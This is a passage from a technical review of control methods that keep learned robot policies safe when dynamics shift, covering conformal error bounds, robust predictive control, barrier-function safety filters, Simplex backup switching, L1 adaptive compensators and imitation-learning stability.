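The last factor is the network's error at the ideal command $U^*$. Inverting the network turns this error into a command error at most $L_{\hat F^{-1}}$ times as large. The plant then turns the command error into a tracking error at most $L_F$ times as large as the command error. Because $U^*$ is unknown, Altiner and colleagues replace the last factor with a conformal bound.

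The test of the certificate used a simulated motor with nonlinear friction. The training data were responses to sums of three components between 0 and 5 cycles per second. With 90% coverage, the conformal bound was 0.446°. Multiplying this by the Lipschitz constants of the inverse network (3.28) and the plant (1.52) gives 2.2° in terms of frequency components. Converting to a peak error over time multiplies the bound by $\sqrt6$, to about 5.4°. The actual peak error on a 15° sinusoid was 0.495°, so the certificate held, but its bound was eleven times the actual error. Cutting off the ideal command at 5 cycles per second would by itself have left an error of 0.462°.

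The certificate requires $L_F$, a property of the unknown plant. Altiner and colleagues assume that $L_F$ is known, but note that it could be estimated from data, which would add a further chance of failure. They also assume that the pair of desired motion and ideal command is drawn independently from the distribution that produced the data. They say this is not restrictive in practice if the reference is in the same class as the training signals and the operating conditions are the same.

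However, this assumption no longer holds when a machine leaves its training conditions, so the guarantee is lost. No component of the training commands had an amplitude above 0.35, so a reference that needs a component of 0.5 could never have been drawn. Its error is therefore not equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and could be larger than every calibration error. The guarantee also fails if the friction changes after calibration, because all the stored errors come from the plant before the change. This design has no feedback loop to reduce the resulting error.

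### Weighting the errors by distance

Weighted conformal prediction gives some calibration errors more weight than others. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives each calibration point the weight $\rho^{d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the new state and command and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The new point has a weight of 1, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the bound is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the weighted errors.

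With 99 calibration points, $\rho = 0.8$ and 90% coverage, the bound becomes infinite when the new point holds more than 10% of the weight. If all the calibration points are 10 units away, the new point holds about 9% and the bound is finite. At 12 units it holds 13% and the bound is infinite, which in effect means that the data are too far away to support any bound. This safeguard depends on the settings. For the simulated car described below, $\rho$ was 0.97, there were at least 2,250 calibration points, and the permitted failure rate was 0.67% per step. Even if all the points were 30 units away, the new point would hold at most about 0.11% of the weight, so the bound would still be finite.

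Weighting does not fully restore the guarantee. The probability that the bound holds falls below $1-\alpha$ by an amount that depends on how different the error distributions are at the calibration points and at the new point. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that this difference grows by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of distance, where they measure the difference as the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event. The loss is then at most

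$$2\epsilon\sum_i \tilde w_i d_i ,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ are the scaled weights. If the weighted distances add up to 2 units, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 lowers 90% coverage to 86%, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 lowers it to 70%. The engineer has to know $\epsilon$ in the region that has no data. Like the norm $B$ for a Gaussian process, it is an assumption that the unknown part of the plant resembles the known part.

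### Planning with a tube around the path

Srinivasan and colleagues use the bound in a robust predictive controller. An ordinary predictive controller executes only the first command of its plan before planning again. The robust version also calculates a tube around the planned path, wide enough to contain every path the plant could take if the model's error stays within the bound. It plans the path together with the feedback that keeps the tube narrow, and requires the whole tube to avoid obstacles. Where the error bound is larger, the tube is wider and the plant stays further from obstacles. After each step, the controller adds the error it has just observed to the calibration set.

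The chances of failure add up over time. At a failure rate of 0.1/15 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over a 15-step plan is 90%, before subtracting the loss from distribution shift. If the controller replans at every step, the guarantee falls to 33% after 100 steps and to zero after 150. The true probability of staying safe may be far higher than the theorem guarantees.

In simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle in a strip of ground that was missing from its training data. In this strip, an extra force turned the car towards the obstacle. An ordinary predictive controller failed in 2 of 10 runs, a version whose error bound was equal in every direction failed in 1, and the full method failed in none. The force switched on abruptly at the edge of the training region, so the error distribution did not change gradually, as the theorem assumes it does. The successes are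 therefore evidence for the method but not for its guarantee.

A second test used a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state. The training data left out a shell 0.2 metres thick around a spherical obstacle, where the drone accelerated downwards more strongly. The robust controller succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the ordinary one in 4. One of the robust controller's two failures was a numerical problem without a collision. The shift was mild, since the added acceleration was at most 0.16 metres per second squared, under 2% of gravity. Planning took 222 milliseconds per step on a laptop, while each step represented 50 milliseconds of flight, so the controller would have to run more than four times as fast to fly a real drone.

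In another car test, with a larger untrained region, the prediction errors at first lay outside the bound. They returned inside it only after the controller had collected errors in the new region. This took longer when the original calibration set was larger, because the new errors then made up a smaller share of the total. The bound is most needed in the early steps, before the controller has any new data.

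The controller can instead avoid having to judge whether to trust the model by staying near its data, but only if a familiar route exists. When Srinivasan and colleagues penalized straying from the calibration points, the car took a longer path around an untrained area, and its average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

### When the safety margin changes the controller

A safety filter is a wrapper that passes on a controller's command if the command is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest one that is. The designer writes a function $h(x)$, called a control barrier function, that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. If the learned model $\hat f$ is wrong by at most $r$, the filter accepts a command $u$ only if

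$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\hat f(x,u) + \gamma h(x) \ge \|\nabla h(x)\|\,r .$$

For a robot at distance $x$ from a wall, with $h = x$, the modelled velocity away from the wall must be at least $r - \gamma x$. With $r = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the robot may approach at up to 0.3 metres per second from 1 metre away, but at the wall it must retreat at 0.2 metres per second or more. Even if its true velocity is lower than modelled by the full 0.2, it doesn't pass through the wall. The filter can only allow for errors that the motors can counter, so if the robot's top speed is 0.1 metres per second, no command meets the condition at the wall.

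*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting the margin $r$ to a conformal bound on the model's errors, recorded while the machine runs, can make a safe machine unsafe. The new margin changes the filter's commands, which take the machine to different states, where the model's errors may exceed the margin.

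In one example, the model is $\dot x = u$, the real plant is $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, and the safe states are those with $x \ge 0$. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so the state grows from its starting point between 0 and 1 and remains safe. After two seconds of data from each run, the 90% bound on the model error is about 1.34. With this margin and $\gamma = 0.5$, the filter requires a command of at least $1.34 - 0.5x$. According to the model, this pushes the state away from the boundary at zero. In the real plant it pushes the state toward the boundary, and the state leaves the safe region within about 0.63 seconds from every starting point. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but calibration had correctly measured its errors under the command of −0.3. The errors are larger under the filter's commands, so the bound no longer holds.

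Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by updating the margin in rounds. In each round they run the current controller and calculate a conformal bound $q_j$ from the new errors. The next margin must cover this bound plus the most that the error could change because of the change in margin:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j| .$$

If the current margin is 2, the new bound is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.3, the smallest margin that satisfies this is 1.23. The allowance makes the margin shrink more slowly than it would if it were based only on the measured errors. The margins converge to a neighbourhood of the correct value if $\kappa$ is below 1/3.

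The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the errors can change when the controller changes. It depends on Lipschitz constants of the real plant, the model and the filter, and the bound on $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run. The guarantee covers only shifts caused by changing the controller, since the plant and the distribution of starting points must stay the same from round to round.

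In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the filter without a margin kept only 26% of runs safe. With a margin chosen by any of the three methods, it kept every run safe.

| Method of choosing the margin | Final margin | Runs in which the error stayed within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.25 | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each round, no allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate with allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% |

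Only the last method reached the required 90%, though the others had no collisions either. The allowance therefore made the bound valid in the maze, but the experiments do not show that it prevented any collisions there. On a simulated pendulum, every method with a margin also kept all runs stable, compared with 36% of runs without a margin.

### Handing control to a backup

A machine can also stop using the learned controller. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches a complex controller, such as a learned policy, and switches to a simple backup controller when safety is in doubt. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. The switch replaces the whole command, whereas a safety filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its condition. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager that combines this idea with predictive control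 and switches to a safe fallback policy in unfamiliar situations.

The backup can help only if it takes over in a state from which it can recover. Consider an unstable plant with a limited command:

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1 .$$

Once $x$ exceeds 1, even the strongest command, −1, cannot bring the state back. Suppose the learned controller fails in the worst way and commands +1 for $T$ seconds before the monitor switches to the backup. A state that began at $x_0$ will have reached $(x_0+1)e^{T}-1$. The backup can bring it back only if this value is below 1, so $x_0$ must be below $2e^{-T}-1$.

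| Time until the switch | Largest starting state that the backup can save |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.90 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.64 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.21 |
| 0.7 seconds | none above zero |

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the learned controller must therefore not operate beyond a state of 0.64, however reliable it appears. A monitor can enforce this limit by switching away from the learned controller whenever the state reaches 0.64, without checking whether the learned model is reliable.

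A monitor that judges the model has to trade detection speed against false alarms. Suppose it compares the model's prediction with the measured motion 50 times a second, and switches away from the model when the error exceeds a threshold that 99% of normal errors stay below. Even under normal conditions, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the errors are independent, waiting for three violations in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every 5.6 hours and adds 0.04 seconds to the delay. On a real machine, successive errors tend to be correlated, so false alarms would be more frequent.

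The two kinds of monitoring signal also detect different shifts. The variance of a Gaussian process can rise before the machine enters an unfamiliar region, which leaves time to switch, but it does not respond to a changed plant. Prediction error can detect that change, but only after it has begun to affect the motion. Using both signals covers more cases than using either alone, though both may miss a constant sensor offset.

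The monitor's switching limit comes from a model of the plant, so a shift can invalidate it as well. If worn actuators halve the available command in the example, the backup can recover only from states below 0.5. A monitor that still switches at 0.6 switches too late for any controller to recover the plant, even if it detects the problem instantly and the backup works as designed.

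## Can an added compensator keep a trained policy working when the dynamics change?

A compensator keeps the trained policy in use when the plant changes, unlike a monitor that switches to a backup. The compensator cancels the difference between the current plant and the plant in training.

Near the level position, and ignoring friction, the elbow's equation of motion was $0.1\ddot q = \tau - 2.9$ in training and is $0.2\ddot q = \tau - 4.9$ with the 0.4 kg tool. If the policy outputs a torque $\pi$, the motor now has to apply $2\pi - 0.9$ to produce the acceleration that $\pi$ would have produced in training. The compensator has to estimate the required torque from the motion alone, and the motor has to be strong enough to deliver it.

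Only the compensator's estimate changes while the machine runs. Engineers choose the rule and constants that produce it beforehand, and the compensator is not trained. It is therefore a fixed loop in the same sense as a PD controller, even if it is called "adaptive".

### Three rules for estimating the difference

Disturbance observers are old enough that *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (2019) marked their 35th anniversary. The estimate of unexplained torque given earlier for the elbow is an unfiltered disturbance observer. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, use a filtered version with the opposite sign,

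$$\hat\tau_d = \frac{\alpha}{s+\alpha}\big(\tau - (Js+d)\,\dot q\big),$$

where $J$ and $d$ are the nominal inertia and friction and $s$ stands for differentiation. The fraction in front is a low-pass filter, which lets through changes slower than about $\alpha$ radians per second and suppresses faster ones. The result is the torque lost to friction, loads and modelling errors, and the compensator adds it back.

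Model-reference adaptive control requires more knowledge. Engineers must know the form of the difference and lack only some numbers. In *MRAC-RL* (2020), the policy controls a simulated copy of the training plant, and an adaptive loop makes the real plant follow the copy. Suppose the copy obeys $\dot x_r = \alpha_r x_r + u_r$ and the real plant $\dot x = \alpha x + u$, with $\alpha$ unknown. Let $\varepsilon = x - x_r$ be the distance between them. The loop applies

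$$u = u_r + \hat k x - (a+\alpha_r)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \dot{\hat k} = -\gamma x\varepsilon ,$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Substituting the command into the two equations gives

$$\dot\varepsilon = -a\varepsilon + (\hat k - k^*)\,x ,$$

where $k^* = \alpha_r - \alpha$ is the correct value of $\hat k$. The quantity $\varepsilon^2 + (\hat k - k^*)^2/\gamma$ then falls at the rate $2a\varepsilon^2$. Since it can't fall below zero, $\varepsilon$ has to die away, provided the copy's own motion stays bounded.

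*Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL* (Guha and Annaswamy, 2021) proves this for plants with several states and known nonlinear functions, including the case where the strength of the command is unknown but its sign is known. The proof does not establish whether $\hat k$ reaches $k^*$. It also does not apply to a gust of wind, which is not an unknown constant multiplied by a known function of the state.

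L1 adaptive control makes no assumption about the form of the difference between the nominal model and the real dynamics. It treats everything the model misses as one disturbance, which it re-estimates many times a second. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) added it to trained policies in simulation. An extended version, *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, includes hardware tests.

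### The L1 scheme, step by step

The nominal plant is $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, and the changed plant is

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\Lambda u + d(t,x).$$

$\Lambda$ is the input gain, the share of the command's normal effect that remains, and $d$ covers everything else. A motor that has lost 40% of its effect has a $\Lambda$ of 0.6. The tool halves the elbow's response to torque, so its $\Lambda$ is 0.5. The total disturbance is $\sigma = g(x)(\Lambda-1)u + d(t,x)$, and the compensator deals with it in four steps:

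1. A state predictor runs the nominal model alongside the plant, using the latest estimate $\hat\sigma$:

$$\dot{\hat x} = f(x) + g(x)u + \hat\sigma - a(\hat x - x).$$

2. Every $T$ seconds, the compensator turns the prediction error into a new estimate, which it holds until the next update:

$$\hat\sigma = -\frac{a}{e^{aT}-1}\,(\hat x - x).$$

3. It splits off the part of $\hat\sigma$ that a command can cancel, and passes this part through a low-pass filter $K/(s+K)$.
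4. It subtracts the filtered estimate from the policy's command and sends the result to the motor.

For a constant disturbance, these equations give an estimate that settles after one update at a fraction $e^{-aT}$ of the true value. In the cart-pole simulations, $a$ was 10 and $T$ was 2 milliseconds, so the estimate captured 98% of the disturbance. With these values, however, a prediction error of one unit changes the estimate by 495 units. This amplifies sensor noise, which the filter has to smooth out. With $K = 200$, the filter's lag leaves about 10% of a disturbance uncancelled when it oscillates at 20 radians per second, and 71% when it oscillates at 200.

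The scheme needs a nominal model in which the command enters linearly, as it does in the equations above. It also needs the sign of the input gain. To see why, suppose the estimate is perfect. The added command $v$ then obeys

$$\dot v = -K\Lambda v + K(1-\Lambda)\pi .$$

For $\Lambda = 0.5$, $v$ settles at $\pi$, which correctly doubles the policy's command. If $\Lambda$ is negative, as with a motor wired backwards, $v$ grows without limit.

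*Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* proves a bound on the estimation error that shrinks towards zero as $T$ does. The proof assumes that the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant, that the disturbance changes at a limited rate and that the sensors are noise-free. It also assumes that the state and the command stay within bounded sets, so the bound cannot be used to prove that they do. Cheng and colleagues (2021) leave a guarantee for the whole loop to future work.

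### Disturbances that a command cannot cancel

A disturbance is matched if it acts through the same channels as the commands, and unmatched if it doesn't. A four-rotor drone's commands set the thrust along its own vertical axis and the turning moment about each of three axes. A worn propeller or a heavier load changes the effect of these commands, so both are matched. A sideways wind is unmatched, because a level drone has no command that pushes it sideways. It must tilt first, so that part of the thrust points into the wind. The L1 scheme estimates unmatched disturbances but leaves them out of its command.

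Cheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated 4.34 kg drone flying to a fixed target, with ten random cases for each kind of change. They reduced the effectiveness of two propellers to between 50% and 100%, or multiplied the mass and inertia by two to five. In both tests the compensated drone flew close to the path it would have taken without the change. (Hovering at five times the mass takes about 213 newtons of thrust instead of 43. A real drone that can lift only twice its weight would stay on the ground, whatever its compensator estimated.)

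In wind, the compensator improved the flights but did not bring them close to the ideal path. The average sideways forces were between 10 and 25, presumably in newtons. This drone has to lean about 30° to hold its position against 25 newtons. The compensator cannot command that lean, so it had to come from the policy, which had been computed for still air.

A policy can sometimes succeed despite an unmatched disturbance. In the cart-pole task, a motor pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The policy came from PILCO, a method that fits a Gaussian process to the plant and improves the policy on that model. With the compensator, the policy succeeded consistently when the cart had six times its normal mass, which is a matched change. It also succeeded when the pole was a third of its normal length, which is partly unmatched, so the policy's own feedback must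 have handled what the compensator did not cancel. In ten tests with random changes to both masses and the pole's length, it failed twice, both times when the pole's mass had changed a great deal.

### Six conditions on a real Pendubot

A Pendubot is an arm with two links and a motor only at the base. The policy has to swing both links up from hanging and balance them upright. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* compares three policies on the real machine. One was trained with PILCO, one with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common trial-and-error method, and one with SAC while the masses and the input gain varied. Each entry below gives the outcome first without the compensator, then with it.

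| Condition | PILCO | SAC | SAC, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Input gain 0.5 | no / yes | no / yes | yes / yes |
| 270 g added to the outer link | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Input gain 0.6, 90 g added | no / yes | no / yes | yes / yes |
| Input gain 0.5, 450 g added | no / yes | no / no | no / yes |
| Rubber band pulling on the middle joint | no / yes | no / yes | yes / yes |
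| Successes | 2 / 6 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 6 |

The compensator turned eight of the nine failures into successes and caused no new failures. Most of this evidence concerns matched disturbances. A change in the outer link's mass is partly unmatched, but all three policies succeeded without the compensator when that mass was doubled. Except for the rubber band, every condition in which a policy failed included a weaker motor, the disturbance the compensator is best suited to. With only one outcome per condition, the difference between five successes and six means little.

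The compensator did all this with a rather poor estimate of the disturbance. On the hardware, $a$ was 150 and $T$ was 5 milliseconds, so the estimate settles at only 47% of a constant disturbance. If the motor has lost half its effect, the compensator restores it to about 65% of normal, and the policy has to tolerate the remaining loss. The simulations of the same machine used an $a$ of 10. With that setting the estimate reaches 95% of the disturbance but responds more strongly to noise, so the hardware setting was probably a compromise.

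The compensator's tuning also depended on the policy. The policy with varied training reacted strongly to small deviations, and the arm vibrated when upright with the usual filter, so the experimenters had to lower the filter's cutoff from 150 to 100 radians per second for one test. An engineer who adds a compensator to a finished policy may therefore have to retune the compensator for that policy.

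### Tracking a simulated run of the policy

In the L1 scheme, the policy still reads the real plant's state. Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *ADAPT*, cut this connection, as *MRAC-RL* later did. They run the policy in the simulator from the machine's starting state and record the states and commands. On the real machine, a predictive controller then tracks the recording. At each step it solves

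$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N}}\ \sum_{k=t}^{t+N} (s_k-\bar s_k)^{\top}Q(s_k-\bar s_k) + (a_k-\bar a_k)^{\top}R(a_k-\bar a_k),$$

where $\bar s_k$ and $\bar a_k$ are the recorded states and commands, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the cost of departing from them. It predicts $s_k$ with a simple model of the plant, which need not be the simulator itself.

If the disturbances and the errors of the simple model are bounded, the real state stays in a tube around the recording. The loss of reward compared with the simulated run is then at most

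$$c\,T\sqrt{w},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $w$ the largest combined disturbance and model error, and $c$ a constant. Four times the disturbance doubles the bound. The theorem doesn't give the tube's width in metres, so it can't guarantee that a robot clears an obstacle. The controller also needs some command in reserve for corrections. If the policy works near the motors' limits, Harrison and colleagues train it with tighter limits.

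The bound requires a reward that changes gradually with the state. A robot rewarded for being near a button loses little reward if it ends up 5 millimetres to one side, but one rewarded only for pressing the button may get no reward at all. Harrison and colleagues expect the method to fail on tasks with this second kind of reward.

One test used a simulated car that had to drive to a target, with hills, steering and acceleration errors, random noise or a wrong steering constant. Tracking the recorded motion gave a penalty 1.5 to 5 times lower than letting the policy drive the car directly. On a simulated two-joint arm with heavier links, tracking brought no clear benefit. The controller followed the recording more closely but used more torque, which the task penalised. The recorded motion suited the light arm, and the method cannot find a better one for the heavy arm.

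### Compensate, or train on varied dynamics?

Engineers can also prepare the policy for changes in advance. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulated plant's masses, friction and other constants during training, so that a single policy has to cope with the variation. *GzDRL* (2026) compares this method with training on fixed values, using a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. Over 1,000 test flights with the mass, inertia and motor lag varied by up to 10%, the policy trained with randomisation scored 643 on average, and the one trained on fixed values scored 440. During training, the randomised policy had scored slightly lower, 398 against 428.

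Randomising the dynamics over wider ranges during training can make the policy worse. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) finds that heavy randomisation makes a racing policy cautious and eventually limits its performance, and *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) reports that wider ranges lower the reward reached in training. On the simulated Pendubot, the Illinois group that developed the L1 scheme obtained a good policy with input gains from 0.5 to 1 and link masses up to four times normal. When they extended the ranges to gains of 0.3 and masses six times normal, the policies got worse.

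Outside the training range, an ordinary policy with the compensator did much better than the good randomised policy. At an input gain of 0.3, the randomised policy deteriorated significantly, while the policy with the compensator lost little performance even at the largest masses. The compensator works without a list of possible changes, provided the change is matched.

Harrison and colleagues found a similar division on their simulated car. They trained a policy while randomising some constants. When there were errors in those constants, the policy did slightly better on average driving the car directly than with the tracking controller, though the results of direct driving were more scattered. With hills and control errors, which were absent from training, the policy did clearly better with the tracking controller. They recommend combining randomised training with the tracking controller.

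Randomisation is the better choice where a compensator's assumptions fail. It needs no equation for the nominal plant, and it can prepare a policy for unmatched disturbances and for contact, where forces change abruptly. However, it does not guarantee that the real plant lies within the simulated range. In *An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (2025), a robot arm pushed a block to random targets, and after randomised training the block's real paths still differed greatly from the simulated ones. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known theoretical bounds on the gap that remains after randomised training assume a finite set of actions, so they do not cover a motor with continuously variable torque.

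The Illinois group suggests randomising the unmatched changes in training and leaving the matched ones to the compensator, so that the policy can be less conservative. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) gives some support for this division. In its tests, policies tolerated disturbances to their own actions, which are matched by definition, better than disturbances to the dynamics or the observations. Training effort is therefore better spent on the latter two. This tolerance has limits, since halving the input gain on the Pendubot made two of the three policies fail.

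### Joining imitation training to an L1 layer

A compensator makes the changed plant behave like the training plant, which helps only if the policy works on the training plant. A policy that imitates an expert may fail even there, because its small errors can compound. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with an architecture called DRIP, which combines a training method to counter compounding errors with an L1 layer to counter changes in the plant.

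The training method, Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL), makes the policy match the slope of the expert's commands as well as their values. Suppose the expert commands $-2x$ and all the recorded states are at $x = 0$. A policy that always outputs zero matches the expert perfectly on these data, but does nothing when the state drifts to 0.1. If the slope has to match too, the policy learns to push back. TaSIL minimises the average over the expert's trajectories of

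$$\tfrac12\Big(\max_t\|\Delta(x_t)\| + \max_t\|\nabla\Delta(x_t)\|\Big),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the difference between the policy's command and the expert's, and $\nabla\Delta$ is its slope.

The guarantee concerns the expected distance between the real state $X_t$, with both parts running, and the state $x^*_t$ that the expert would have reached on the nominal plant. Gahlawat and colleagues insert a third state between them, $x'_t$, which the learned policy would have reached on the nominal plant. The triangle inequality then gives

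$$\mathbb{E}\|X_t - x^*_t\| \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|x'_t - x^*_t\|}_{\le\,\rho_{\text{policy}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|X_t - x'_t\|}_{\le\,\rho_{\text{uncertainty}}} .$$

The policy term depends on the training, not the compensator, and shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$ with the number $n$ of expert trajectories. Going from 20 trajectories to 200 would make it between five and six times smaller. The uncertainty term depends on the L1 layer and the size of the unknown forces, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

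The two terms are finite only if the nominal plant under the expert is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. The unknown forces may grow at most in proportion to the state, and the engineer must know the constant of proportionality. The expert's and the learned policy's commands must have limited slopes, and these slopes may change only at a limited rate. The nominal model, which may itself be learned, must be almost exact on the expert's trajectories.

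The connection between TaSIL and the L1 layer is still weak in two places. The L1 theorem requires the learned policy to keep the nominal plant's motion bounded, which TaSIL alone does not ensure. Gahlawat and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance from the expert runs in the training set instead of from new runs by the same expert. The L1 layer also requires contraction under the learned policy, but they assume it only under the expert. They argue that the layer can treat the difference between the two policies as another disturbance.

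The numerical test of DRIP used an artificial plant with four states and 20 training trajectories. On the nominal plant, the TaSIL policy stayed close to the expert. The test then added random noise and an unknown force that grew with the distance from the origin. In 100 simulated runs with these disturbances, the plant became unstable under the policy alone. With the L1 layer, it was stable and the distance from the expert stayed bounded. The plant had four commands for its four states, so every disturbance was matched. The test therefore doesn't show how DRIP would handle the sideways wind that caused problems for the simulated drone.

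### Recent tests on real robots

Yamamori and colleagues apply the idea to individual joints. Their simulator gives every joint an ideal spring-and-damper response to the policy's target, and a controller on each real motor makes the joint respond in the same way. It combines feedforward, PID feedback and the disturbance observer described above. Write $F$ for the simulated response, $P$ for the real motor, $K$ for the feedback, $\Delta$ for the fractional error of the motor model and $d$ for a disturbing torque. Without the observer, the joint's motion is

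$$y = \Big(1 + \frac{\Delta}{1+PK}\Big)Fr + \frac{P}{1+PK}\,d .$$

The feedback divides the model error by $1+PK$, the same factor as for a learned feedforward command.

They measured this departure on a single joint following a sine wave and on a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight with a policy trained only in simulation.

| Controller on each motor | Single joint | End of the arm |
|---|---|---|
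| Factory controller | 0.049 rad | 37 mm |
| Hand-tuned PD | 0.033 rad | 4.7 mm |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.0026 rad | 2.6 mm |
| With disturbance observer | 0.0018 rad | 1.3 mm |

The single-joint comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two controllers, which track the commanded angle rather than the simulated response. The arm is the better test because its policy had learned to rely on that response. The observer halved the remaining error on the arm. A competing method that learns a correction to the policy's actions from real runs did not do much better than the factory controller.

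The same approach let a 22-joint humanoid walk and a wheeled robot climb a slope without further training. Neither demonstration included a comparison, and both policies also had randomised training, so the results don't show how much the compensation contributed. The motors had gear ratios of 99:1 and about 502:1. At such ratios the motor's inertia outweighs the limb's, so a constant inertia is a good model. Yamamori and colleagues warn that this does not hold for robots whose motors drive the joints almost directly.

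The method also needs access to the motor controller, which many manufacturers of commercial arms do not allow. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) places the L1 layer above the built-in joint controller, where it corrects the velocity of the robot's hand. The state at this level is the hand's position and the command is a velocity in the same directions, so every disturbance is matched. The paper tests the layer on learned handwriting motions.

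When a robot works beside people, a compensator that cancels every unexplained force also cancels a person's push, so the arm becomes stiff when it should give way. Jaszczuk and Figueroa (2025), in *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference*, therefore cancel only the weight of an unknown load. Their detector classifies joint torques that rise quickly and then stay high as a load, and other patterns as contact with a person. After detecting a load, the system records 200 milliseconds of data. A network trained on 350 simulations makes a first estimate of the load's mass and centre of mass, which a statistical procedure then refines. On a real seven-joint arm, the process took about 400 milliseconds, even when a person added heavy items to a basket hanging from the arm or took them out. Under this rule, the detector could mistake a person leaning steadily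 on the arm for a load.

Estimates are also less accurate on real machines than in simulation. *ADAPT* (2026), a humanoid method unrelated to the one from 2017, tested a disturbance observer on a Unitree G1 robot. The observer detected when disturbances began and their relative sizes, but its errors were larger than in simulation. This method and some recent drone controllers, including two in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026), give the estimate to the policy as an input instead of using it to cancel the disturbance. The estimate is then part of the policy's training data and can differ after deployment. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026), the observer's output followed a different trend on the real arm than in the simulator,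 even with the same weight attached and the same commanded motion. The simulated arm had to be matched more closely to the real one before the policy could transfer reliably.

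## Does a low-level tracking loop stop a learned policy's errors from growing?

Most learned policies for robot arms run without a compensator and send target angles to a fast PD loop on each joint. The loop counteracts bumps and smooths out slightly wrong targets, but the policy computes its next target from the new state, so whether a small error fades or grows depends on the loop and the policy together.

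### A stable system beneath the policy

If two copies of the elbow receive the same sequence of targets but start a few degrees apart, their motions converge. This is because each PD loop pulls its forearm towards the shared target with 40 newton-metres per radian, while gravity can push the two forearms apart with at most 2.9 newton-metres per radian. After a brief transient, the distance between the motions shrinks by about a third every 20-millisecond policy step.

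Simchowitz and colleagues define this property as exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take any two runs of a plant, with states $x$ and $x'$ and commands $u$ and $u'$. The plant has the property if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

The effects of different starting points and of each difference between the commands fade over time. If the commands never differ by more than $\epsilon$, the states end up no more than $C\epsilon/(1-\rho)$ apart. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this bound is $10\epsilon$.

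Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that a fast tracking loop gives a robot arm this property when the commands are desired positions. If the policy instead commands a step relative to the measured position, such as 2 millimetres to the left, the loop has no fixed target to return the arm to after a bump, so the offset stays. The loop also stabilises only the joints. A legged robot can hold every joint at its target and still fall over, and the loop doesn't put back a cup that the gripper has knocked aside.

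### A small training error that grows in use

Consider a stable plant with one state,

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t),$$

and an expert who keeps it at zero by commanding nothing. A policy learns from recordings that stay within 0.01 of zero, and outputs $u = 0.2x$ instead of 0. Its largest error on the recordings is 0.002, which looks excellent. But the state now obeys $x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t)$, so an offset of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 in 50 steps. If the policy had done nothing, the offset would have shrunk to 0.00005.

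The plant still has the stability property, but that property guarantees a bounded deviation only when command errors are bounded, and here the command error grows with the deviation. In each step the plant removes 10% of the deviation and the policy adds 20%, so the deviation grows. A model error with slope $L$ can overcome a feedback gain $k$ in much the same way.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a better learning method can't always prevent this. They construct a family of problems in which the plant is stable in the above sense, both alone and under the expert's control, and in which the plant and the expert respond smoothly. With $n$ demonstrations, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about $\epsilon_n$. Yet for every learning method that returns a policy of a certain simple type, the family contains a plant on which the expected loss after $H$ steps is at least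 a constant times

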